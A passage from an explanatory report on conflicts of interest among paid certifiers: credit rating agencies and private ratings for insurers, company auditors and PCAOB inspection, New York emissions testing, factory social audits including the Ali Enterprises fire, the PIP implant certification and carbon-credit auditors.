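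The SEC also adopted rules in 2014 that kept sales staff out of rating decisions and required agencies to publish more comparable records of their performance. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018) found that investors learned more from changes in corporate bond ratings after Dodd-Frank than before it, except for safe bonds that were costly to analyse. But Dodd-Frank followed a severe crisis, which could have made both agencies and investors more careful without any new law.

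In 2013 the European Union introduced a rotation rule, which limited an agency to four years of rating re-securitizations (products built from tranches of earlier deals) with assets from the same originator. The rule was meant to give agencies less reason to please a client they were about to lose. But few such products were being sold in Europe by then, and EU law has banned most new ones since 2019, so the rule has produced very little evidence about whether rotation works. The 2013 rules also required two ratings for every structured product and asked issuers to consider a smaller agency. This gives newcomers a way into the market, but evidence from American CMBS suggests that they may get in by offering easier ratings.

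Dodd-Frank also required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. But US states regulate insurers, and the state regulators' common body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), kept a 2004 rule that automatically converts an approved agency's rating into the NAIC's own grade. That grade determines how much capital the insurer must hold. About 80% of insurers' fixed-income securities are graded this way, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

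### Private ratings for life insurers

The arrangement's hardest test is now private credit, meaning loans made outside banks and the public bond market. Many of these loans have "private-letter" ratings, which only the issuer and selected investors can see. Other agencies and outside investors can't easily criticize ratings they can't see, so there is little of the pressure that Egan-Jones put on S&P.

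Life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated bonds in 2018 and $481 billion, or 12.2% of their bond portfolios, in 2025, according to figures from Columbia Business School researchers reported by Private Equity Wire. S&P Global (2026) calculated that life insurers spent nearly $30 billion on such bonds in the third quarter of 2025 alone. The International Monetary Fund found that smaller agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019, while the three largest agencies stayed at about 1,000, Institutional Investor reports.

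Letting investors pay would do little to help when the investors are insurers, because a higher rating lets an insurer hold less capital. According to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*, Egan-Jones is one of the firms that provide private ratings to insurers. It earned its record as a check on S&P in a different business, whose clients wanted to know about risk.

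Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) compared their own grades for 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The gap was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), which issues many private ratings, objects that the sample was tiny, since insurers held 8,152 privately rated securities. KBRA also notes that its rival Fitch had used the report to promote its own ratings. The NAIC withdrew the report in 2025.

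The sample was also far from random. An insurer unhappy with the NAIC's grade had a reason to look for a private rating, and less reason to use one that was no better. The 109 securities could therefore come from insurers successfully shopping for better ratings, and private ratings in general might be much less inflated. This makes the estimate weaker, but the problem remains because such shopping is one of the things regulators are worried about.

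The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, warned in October 2025 that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give better ratings, which could "lead to inflated assessments of creditworthiness" (*BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, 2025). The SEC's credit-ratings office has also drawn attention to insurers' growing use of private ratings.

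In June 2026, the Columbia researchers concluded from larger-scale evidence that private ratings systematically understate risk, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). Insurers later wrote down privately rated bonds more often than publicly rated ones with the same NAIC grade, yet agencies downgraded the private ones less often. This evidence is more persuasive than a disagreement between two opinions because it compares ratings with later outcomes. However, private loans may differ from public bonds in other ways, and no sudden change divided similar loans into two groups the way the 1974 switch divided bonds. KBRA accepts that there are "pockets of regulatory sensitivity" but disputes that inflation is widespread.

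In an August 2024 amendment, state regulators gave the NAIC's staff the power to challenge agency ratings they consider unreasonable. The staff were due to start in January 2026. KBRA's *Private Credit* reported a delay, but NAIC minutes from summer 2026 describe the power as operational. The staff ask the insurer for documents, make their own assessment and discuss it with the insurer. According to an NAIC brief, they can ask for the rating to be set aside only if it differs from their own by at least three notches. The average gap in the withdrawn comparison was 2.74 notches, which is below that threshold.

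## Company auditors: failures, auditor switching and public inspection

Every company listed on an American stock exchange must have an outside firm audit its accounts each year. The auditor examines a sample of the underlying records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances. The company pays the fee, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 its audit committee, a group of directors who are independent of management, has had the final say over which firm to hire.

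Auditors should find it harder to be lenient than rating agencies do. They all apply the same accounting rules to American companies, so none can offer a more generous method. Investors who lose money can also sue them. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and publishes the results. Some researchers see the PCAOB as a model for supervising AI auditors.

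A PCAOB inspection is a weaker check than the back-checks in Gujarat, because the inspectors work from the auditor's files and the company's published accounts. According to PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022), they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can tell whether the auditor collected enough evidence, but they often can't tell whether the accounts were right.

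### Enron and consulting income

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after using partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Andersen also took Carl Bass, one of its accounting specialists, off Enron matters after he objected to some of Enron's accounting and Enron complained about him.

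Consulting roughly doubled the income Andersen would lose by upsetting Enron. But the audit fee of $25 million was already a strong reason to keep the client happy, so we can't tell whether Andersen would have been stricter without the consulting. Sarbanes-Oxley later restricted this kind of consulting.

*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) tested whether consulting income generally makes auditors lenient. It studied companies in financial trouble, whose auditors had to decide whether to issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may not survive the next year. Auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to give the warning, and the size of the audit fee made no difference either. DeFond and colleagues suggest that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the benefit of pleasing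 a client.

This is good evidence that consulting does not routinely corrupt auditors, but it is less informative about cases like Enron. If a company fails soon after its auditor gave no warning, everyone can see the mistake. Enron's auditors were deciding how the company should account for complicated partnerships, and outsiders had little chance of noticing if those decisions favoured the company.

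### Wirecard and BF Borgers

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY did not ask a bank in Singapore to confirm money Wirecard supposedly held there, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. Asking the bank directly is routine in an audit. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years.

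It is hard to say how much the payment arrangement contributed to this. The laboratory experiments on bias suggest that auditors who want to keep a client may find its documents more convincing than they should. But Wirecard was also deceiving its auditor, and an auditor working for investors might have accepted the same forgeries.

BF Borgers, a firm near Denver, is a clearer case of competition rewarding poor work. Its low fees attracted small companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024), an opinion piece by a former PCAOB official. Fortune (2024) reports that it had the eighth-most publicly traded clients of any American audit firm, though about 84% of them traded outside the main exchanges. The NZ Herald puts its staff at 50, including 10 certified accountants.

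The PCAOB's inspectors found that one partner at an audit firm was responsible for 147 audits in a year, which leaves less than two working days for each. They examined ten of the firm's audits and found serious deficiencies in all ten. In one, the auditors did nothing to check whether customers actually owed the company the money it claimed. The firm's reviewers all signed off work with the initials "DA", using a login that other staff could also use.

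In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged BF Borgers and its owner with fraud. It found that staff had copied paperwork from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million in total and accepted a permanent ban from auditing companies that report to the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

In 2019, inspectors had already found serious deficiencies in eight of the nine BF Borgers audits they reviewed. The firm had 80 clients then, 168 at the start of the 2021 inspection and 173 in January 2024, more than a year after the date of the report that found all ten audits deficient. Its clients therefore did not leave in large numbers after inspectors reported the deficiencies. Many probably wanted an audit mainly because the law required one. The PCAOB also has to keep its criticisms of a firm's quality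 control secret for a year, to give the firm time to fix the problems.

### Switching auditors for a better opinion

A company can't hide a bad audit opinion the way a bond issuer can discard a bad rating, but it can dismiss the auditor before the opinion is due. Early US studies of companies that changed auditors after an unfavourable opinion found that the new auditor was generally no more favourable than the old one, which suggested that switching didn't help.

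Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping*, made a better comparison by estimating each British company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched. A struggling company might face an 80% chance of a bad opinion from its current auditor and a 60% chance from a new one. If it switches, it will probably still get a bad opinion, so the switch looks useless even though it improved the company's odds. Another company might keep its auditor because its chance of a bad opinion is 20% if it stays and 30% if it switches. A study that looks only at companies that switched would miss this second form of opinion-shopping.

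Lennox found that British companies tended to keep or replace their auditor depending on which choice lowered their chance of a bad opinion. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) found the same among American companies from 1996 to 1998, and estimated that 17% of auditor dismissals were attempts to get a better opinion. These dismissals came later in the reporting year than others, when managers had a better idea of what the auditor would say and a new auditor had less time to find problems.

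Audit committees were less likely to approve of these dismissals, which suggests the committees offered some protection. But independent members were more likely to leave a committee that had disapproved. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out. Committees have had more power over the choice of auditor since 2002, so the problem may be smaller now.

In *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) used data from 2005 to 2011 to test whether companies shopped for favourable opinions on their internal controls after the 2002 reforms. Internal controls are a company's safeguards against errors and fraud in its accounts. An auditor must give an adverse opinion if it finds a "material weakness", but may give a clean one if the problem is only a "significant deficiency". Honest auditors can disagree about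 how to classify a problem, so a company can gain by looking for a more lenient auditor.

Newton and colleagues found that companies seemed to shop successfully for clean opinions on their controls, mostly in cities where audit firms competed most closely. This is some of the most direct evidence that competition between certifiers helps clients find a lenient one. It is not conclusive, because companies in competitive cities may differ in other ways, and the result depends on how well the researchers estimated the opinion an auditor would have given. They also found no clear sign that companies shopped to avoid going-concern warnings.

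*Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* found that American companies in financial distress, which may have the most reason to try, kept or switched auditors to avoid a warning that they might go out of business. Companies that avoided a warning by switching were more likely to fail without having received one, but those that avoided it by keeping their auditor were not. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors* found that after changing auditors, companies revised their accounting estimates more often, and by larger amounts, in ways that increased reported profit. The companies that did this were more likely to have to correct their accounts later.

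Some opinion shopping may be harmless or even useful, because the old auditor can be wrong. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches (2019)* studied companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm. Those that avoided a going-concern warning this way tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy and moved to offices that gave few false alarms. Moving to a different firm looks more worrying, because the later failures and corrections suggest that the old auditor was often right.

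### Making companies change auditors

Compulsory rotation of audit firms is one remedy if auditors are lenient because they want to keep a client for decades. The PCAOB raised the idea in 2011 but dropped it in 2013 after strong opposition from companies and politicians. Newton and colleagues report that some critics feared rotation would increase shopping for lenient auditors, because firms would compete for more audits and might promise favourable treatment to win them. A former head of Deloitte warned that companies could also pass off a switch they wanted as one the rules required.

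Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since the 1970s. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of Italian companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. South Korea required rotation from 2006 to 2010. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) found no significant change in audit quality, although audits became more expensive. A new auditor has less to lose by being strict but also knows less about the company, and these effects may roughly cancel out. Even so, the European Union has generally limited audit firms to ten years with a listed client since 2016, with extensions in some cases.

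Changing the individual partner in charge is cheaper than changing firms, because the audit firm keeps its knowledge of the client. The United States requires it every five years. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied a similar rule in China, using unusual data on the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Auditors made more corrections in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. Partners may have been more careful when they knew that a colleague was about to take over their work. This resembles the effect of a back-check, and the company still pays the same firm.

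### What inspection changed

Inspection seems to have driven some weak auditors out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. The firms that left had been worse on average than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning from their next auditor. Other parts of the law could also have led small firms to leave.

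*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) makes a cleaner comparison. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect foreign auditors whose clients sell shares in the United States, but some governments blocked inspections. Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect gave more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses than those it could not, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Lamoreaux found no such differences before inspections began. Excessive caution could partly explain the additional warnings, but it would not easily explain the fewer signs of earnings manipulation.

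Clients in both groups still chose and paid their auditors, so a paid certifier can apparently become stricter without a change in who pays it. The Gujarat trial could not show this because it changed several things at once.

### The latest deficiency rates

The usual measure of an inspected firm's performance is its "Part I.A deficiency rate". An audit counts as deficient if inspectors believe that the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion when it gave it. In 2025 the PCAOB examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these rates. (The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.)

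| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| American Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| Other American firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller American firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

An audit missing a bank confirmation would count as deficient whether or not the money was there, so an 8% rate does not mean that 8% of the Big Four's clients published false accounts. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the audit industry's association, the Center for Audit Quality, notes that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. This figure seems to cover only the six largest firms. Inspectors may also miss wrong accounts, since they can't see the companies' books.

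The rate for all audits could well be lower than these rates, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, and they concentrate on the difficult parts. The PCAOB also warns against comparing its results between firms or over time.

Even with that caution, the gap between large and small firms is striking. It fits the theory that a certifier with more future profit to lose will be more careful. But large firms can afford better training and technology, and they audit different kinds of company, which could also explain the gap. And large size doesn't guarantee good audits. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports 2025 rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the two largest American firms after the Big Four.

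### Whether the inspectors have become more lenient

The Big Four's improvement in 2025 was so large that some people doubt it. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that the deficiency rate would have been 14% to 17% if earlier trends had continued. He puts the odds of the improvement arising by chance at 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

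Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Audit firms can challenge a draft report in private. The previous year's Big Four reports all carried the same date, but the latest were spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms contested theirs. Kramer admits that this is speculation.

The other figures are mixed. The Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, so 8% is less unusual than the recent trend suggests. Rates also fell sharply at small American firms, which have little political influence, so special treatment for the Big Four can't fully explain the drop. More lenient inspections of all firms could explain it, although the rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios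 Logothetis, says its staff are still trying to identify the causes.

Outsiders can't tell from deficiency rates alone whether audits improved, because fewer findings could mean better audits or less demanding inspectors. Someone would have to judge a sample of audits from both years by the same standard.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced most of the PCAOB's board. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9% to the PCAOB's budget and about 5% to its staff.

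The PCAOB's inspections are changing too. In June, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported that Logothetis wanted to revamp the inspection programme and audit firms' new quality-control standard. That standard, QC 1000, is due to take effect on 15 December 2026, according to *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026). The PCAOB has appointed a council to advise it on modernizing inspections. One large law firm has told audit firms that there has never been a better time to challenge inspectors' findings.

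Public companies and securities brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, whose total fell by 18.4% to $306 million after the budget cuts. They can't take that money to a more lenient inspector, whereas a company can switch to a more lenient auditor. But the SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget, so a new administration can weaken inspections without changing the law.

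## Product tests, factory audits and sustainability labels

A car emissions test has a simpler result than a company audit because the car either passes or fails. Garages also carry out millions of these tests, so researchers can detect quite small differences between lenient and strict garages. Factory audits provide another large dataset. Much of the evidence on medical devices and sustainability labels comes from scandals, which can show how a certificate came to be wrong but not how often this happens.

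### Car emissions tests in New York

American states that require emissions tests mostly leave the testing to licensed private garages, which motorists choose and pay. Motorists need a pass to stay on the road and have little reason to care whether the result is accurate, much like a bank that needs an investment-grade rating to satisfy its regulator.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers all of New York State's computer-based tests of ordinary petrol vehicles from 2007 to 2010, a total of 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages. The results therefore don't depend on which garages got caught cheating.

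New York fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete on price. But most of them also repaired cars, and an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs. A garage therefore had far more to gain from keeping a customer than from the test fee, much as the heater laboratory had a consulting contract at stake.

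Each additional garage within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, the area and the year. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival led garages to pass about one in a hundred of the cars they would otherwise have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals.

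To test whether areas with more garages simply have better-maintained cars, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages owned by organizations such as police departments and power companies, which tested only their owners' vehicles. These garages did not have higher pass rates when there were more garages nearby. Competition also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

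The most convincing comparison is between older and newer cars, which New York tested under different rules. Cars built since 1996 have a computer that records faults. A mechanic can erase a fault without repairing it, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which stay unset until the car has been driven for a while. New York let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two unset indicators but allowed newer cars only one, which made the older cars easier to pass dishonestly. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

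Nobody retested the cars, so the study infers leniency instead of measuring it as the Gujarat back-checks did. Legitimate repairs could explain some of the difference, because a mechanic who fixes a fault may also reset the indicators, and an older car can then pass sooner. It is less clear why such repairs would become more common as the number of nearby competitors rises.

Bennett and colleagues also conclude that new garages lead a race to the bottom, because their pass rates rose about four times as fast with each nearby rival as those of established garages. But most new garages were probably still stricter than their established neighbours. With no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established one's. By these figures, a new garage would need five nearby rivals before its pass rate exceeded that of an established garage with the same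 number, and the average was 1.6.

Competition from nearby garages also explains only a small part of the leniency. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed, while an extra rival adds only one in a hundred. A garage with no rival within two blocks still wants repair work, and its customers can drive to another garage further away. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The number of test results also dropped sharply at the legal limit, similar to the pattern in Gujarat, where auditors placed readings just below the limit there.

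In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on its garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Even so, garages with more rivals passed more cars, so the threat of losing a licence did not remove the incentive to be lenient.

### Who pays for factory audits, and who carries them out

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire outside auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one of the world's largest social auditing companies carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

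The average audit reported 6.5 violations, such as child labour, pay below the minimum wage or blocked fire exits. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the gap.

In nearly all cases the brand decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The study is therefore a fairly good test of payment without choice, for which Pensamiento and Valdés found no detectable effect in the laboratory. The two findings are compatible, because an effect of 8% would be hard to detect in a small experiment. Factory managers, unlike the laboratory participants, could also offer an auditor future work or a bribe.

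The 8% could still overstate the effect of payment. If brands stopped paying once they trusted a factory, the factories that paid for their own audits would actually have had fewer violations. People at the auditing company told the researchers that brands did not decide this way, but nobody went back to the factories to check the reports.

The inspectors themselves made about as much difference as the source of the fee:

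| Difference between audits | Effect on violations reported |
|---|---|
| Factory or agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, instead of all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, instead of all-male | 7% more |
| Seven more training courses for the best-trained member | About one more violation |

The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending particular kinds of team to the worst factories. If two teams would report different numbers of violations at the same factory, at least one report is wrong, whoever paid for it. Returning auditors may have grown friendly with the managers, or may have kept looking for the same problems. (Factories do tend to improve between audits, but Short and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier visits.)

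These differences suggest that a brand could get stricter audits without changing who pays by sending better-trained auditors and not sending the same ones back. Auditors found only about 0.2 more violations on surprise visits, which campaigners often recommend, and that difference could be due to chance.

One company conducted all of these audits, so the study can't show whether competition between auditing companies makes them lenient. It also gives every violation the same weight, so a locked fire exit, which could kill hundreds of people, counts the same as a missing first-aid kit.

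### The Ali Enterprises fire

In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a working-conditions standard owned by Social Accountability International, a non-profit in New York.

The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012) reported that the factory's certificate came from RINA, an Italian company and one of the inspection firms licensed by an affiliate of Social Accountability International. RINA left the inspection to a Pakistani firm, RI&CA, which it supervised by telephone and at meetings in the Middle East. Industry officials said RINA never sent its own staff to Karachi.

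RI&CA's inspections led to 118 SA8000 certificates between 2007 and 2012. Bureau Veritas, a larger rival, had issued 46 in Pakistan over a period twice as long, so RI&CA's rate was about five times as high. Monitors from England reported their suspicions to Social Accountability International, whose affiliate increased its supervision but took no further action. The high number of certificates was a good reason to reinspect some of the factories, though it doesn't prove leniency, since a firm could also grow by charging low prices or being well connected.

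The Pakistani government also gave inspectors an incentive to pass factories. It offered up to 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards the cost of an SA8000 inspection, but paid the full amount only if the factory got the certificate. If a factory was counting on the subsidy to pay its inspector, the inspector could have trouble collecting its fee after failing the factory. In 2011 Social Accountability International advised the three firms that inspected for SA8000 in Pakistan to stop accepting this money unless they could show they were impartial. Two stopped, but RINA's partner continued.

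Another inspector had visited the factory in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 for a European clothing company that was considering buying from it, and he found a locked fire exit each time. Managers showed him safety-training forms supposedly signed by workers, but the workers told him they had neither received the training nor signed the forms. He recalled that when he raised the problems, the owners said they had SA8000 certification and told him, "Whether you pass us or fail us, that's your issue. We don't care." The owners could ignore a strict inspector because they had found another who would pass them.

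RINA says that photographs taken after the fire seem to show very different conditions from those during the audit about two months earlier. RI&CA finished its inspection on 5 July, and the other inspector found the locked exit that same month, so any change must have happened quickly. RINA has not released the audit report, citing legal reasons. A Karachi court later convicted two men of arson and sentenced them to death, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. Arson would explain how the fire started, but not why so many workers could not escape.

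The inspectors' dependence on the factory does not fully explain the disaster, because the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had commissioned its own audits. In KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi [Pakistan]* (2014), the company says that an independent firm audited the factory four times, until no fire-safety problems remained. The last audit was in December 2011, between two of the visits that found a locked exit. KiK was already buying jeans from Ali Enterprises and would have had to find another supplier if the factory had failed. The company that employed the stricter inspector had not yet placed any orders, so it had less to lose if the factory failed.

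Victims' families and campaigners filed a complaint against RINA in 2018 under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD, RINA took part in mediation but refused to sign the settlement. In December 2020 the Italian government's contact point recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" to the families, without implying that RINA was liable. RINA lost some of its reputation over the certification and, for a time at least, its SA8000 business in Pakistan, but the complaint procedure did not make it pay for the harm.

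Under the Pakistan Accord, a newer scheme signed by clothing brands, the Accord's own engineers inspect factories, so the factories can't choose their inspectors. International Accord's *14 Years Since the Baldia Factory Fire* (2026) reports 449 initial inspections but only 207 follow-up inspections. These figures show that the scheme is active. But someone outside the Accord would have to reinspect the same factories to show whether its engineers miss fewer locked exits than inspectors chosen by factories.

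### Breast implants and the limits of liability

European makers of medical devices such as breast implants need a certificate from an approved private company, called a notified body, and can choose which one to hire. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, which certified that PIP's implants met safety rules. But PIP was filling them with industrial-grade silicone.

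TÜV argued that it was hired to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). If a certifier sees only the process, a dishonest manufacturer can show inspectors one process and use another for the rest of the year. A buyer who sees the certificate may assume that somebody tested the implant.

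A French appeals court decided in 2021 that TÜV should still have noticed the fraud. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges pointed to an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made. Suppose a company makes 10,000 implants that each need 300 grams of gel, or three tonnes in total. If its invoices show that it bought only one tonne of approved gel, an inspector can tell without opening an implant that the rest came from somewhere else.

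The PIP case is weak evidence that TÜV was lenient to keep a client. The judges blamed TÜV for not checking properly, which could equally result from saving effort or trusting PIP too much. PIP was also committing fraud, as Wirecard was when it deceived EY.

The PIP case is more informative about liability. A lower court found TÜV liable in 2013. An appeals court cleared it in 2015, and hundreds of women faced having to return the damages they had received. The 2021 ruling went against TÜV again, in favour of more than 13,000 women. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports a later award to 13 victims, averaging €16,555 each. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes how French appeals courts had reached such different conclusions that the country's Supreme Court issued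 four decisions on the dispute in May 2023, a decade after the first ruling.

Penalties this late and unpredictable do less to make a certifier inspect carefully. In the heater example, $2,500 of liability was enough to make $2,000 of careful testing worthwhile. If the laboratory thinks a court has only a one-in-three chance of making it pay, it expects to lose about $833, and skimping is profitable again.

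The 2021 ruling may nonetheless make other certifiers more careful. In *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the law firm CMS warns notified bodies that a manufacturer's fraud may not protect them from liability if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it, and that they may owe damages to distributors as well as patients.

### Carbon credits and their auditors

Under many sustainability labels, several inspectors compete to apply one standard. For forest, palm-oil and organic labels, the label's owner or a government generally writes the rules, and the grower or logger hires an approved inspector.

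Carbon credit auditing works in a similar way. A project, such as one that protects a forest, sells credits to companies that want to offset their emissions. Drilled explains that the project's developer hires an auditor from a list approved by the registry that issues the credits. Verra is the largest registry, and the auditors include large European inspection companies such as SGS, DNV and Bureau Veritas.

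Auditors of forest projects have to judge how much forest would have been lost without the project, which they can't observe. Suppose a developer predicts that a forest would otherwise lose 1,000 hectares. The forest loses 200, and the developer claims credit for saving 800. If the forest would have lost only 300, the project saved 100 hectares and the credits overstate its benefit eightfold. An auditor can use satellite images to confirm that 200 hectares disappeared, but not to confirm that 1,000 would have disappeared without the project.

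The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles, a former enforcement chief at the US Environmental Protection Agency, studied the auditors of 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found to greatly overstate their benefits. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025), they found that 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had signed off on such projects.

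The study started with projects already known to be bad, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all audits that were wrong. An auditor that approved one bad project among hundreds would count the same as one that approved only bad projects. If an auditor wrongly approves 5% of projects and has audited 20, its chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The figure would therefore be unsurprising even if most audits were sound.

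In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, an editorial in Science, Giles and Coglianese (2025) report that most of the carbon offset projects that researchers have examined closely greatly exaggerated their benefits, and that more than 80% of issued credits might not represent real reductions in emissions. Auditors have to approve projects before the registry issues credits, so audits have often failed to stop this exaggeration.

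Verra defended its system as rigorous in a reply described in reddmonitor's *Caveat emptor*. It said that the studies behind the criticism seemed to have "worked backward from a predetermined conclusion" and that it was introducing new methods for calculating credits.

Those methods affect how much blame the auditors deserve. If a registry's method allows a developer to assume too much deforestation, an honest auditor who follows it will approve too many credits, and randomly assigning auditors would achieve little. The 64% figure fits this explanation quite well, because bad approvals were spread across many auditors. If the main problem were developers shopping for a few lenient firms, one might expect a smaller group of auditors to account for most of the bad approvals.

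Giles and Coglianese also put most of the blame on the system. Giles told Mongabay that the aim was "not to blame auditors", because the system made independent reviews impossible (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025). According to the study, as quoted by Drilled, sellers, buyers and registries all gain when projects claim more credits. A company that buys credits to advertise itself as carbon neutral can make the same claim with a worthless credit as with a good one, and exaggerated credits are cheaper to produce. Letting buyers choose and pay the auditor might therefore change very little, just as insurers that can choose private credit ratings have no reason to look for strict ones.

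### When the labels themselves compete

A separate problem arises when several labels with different standards compete for the same producers. In forestry, for example, environmental groups including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund helped set up the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. The American timber industry's trade association soon created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave companies more flexibility. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) uses this rivalry to introduce a model of whether a second label helps the environment.

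In their model, a non-governmental organization (NGO) offers one label to maximize total environmental improvement, and the industry offers another to maximize profits. Inspectors make no mistakes, and buyers know exactly what each label requires. Any harm in the model therefore comes from the choice of standards, not from lenient inspection.

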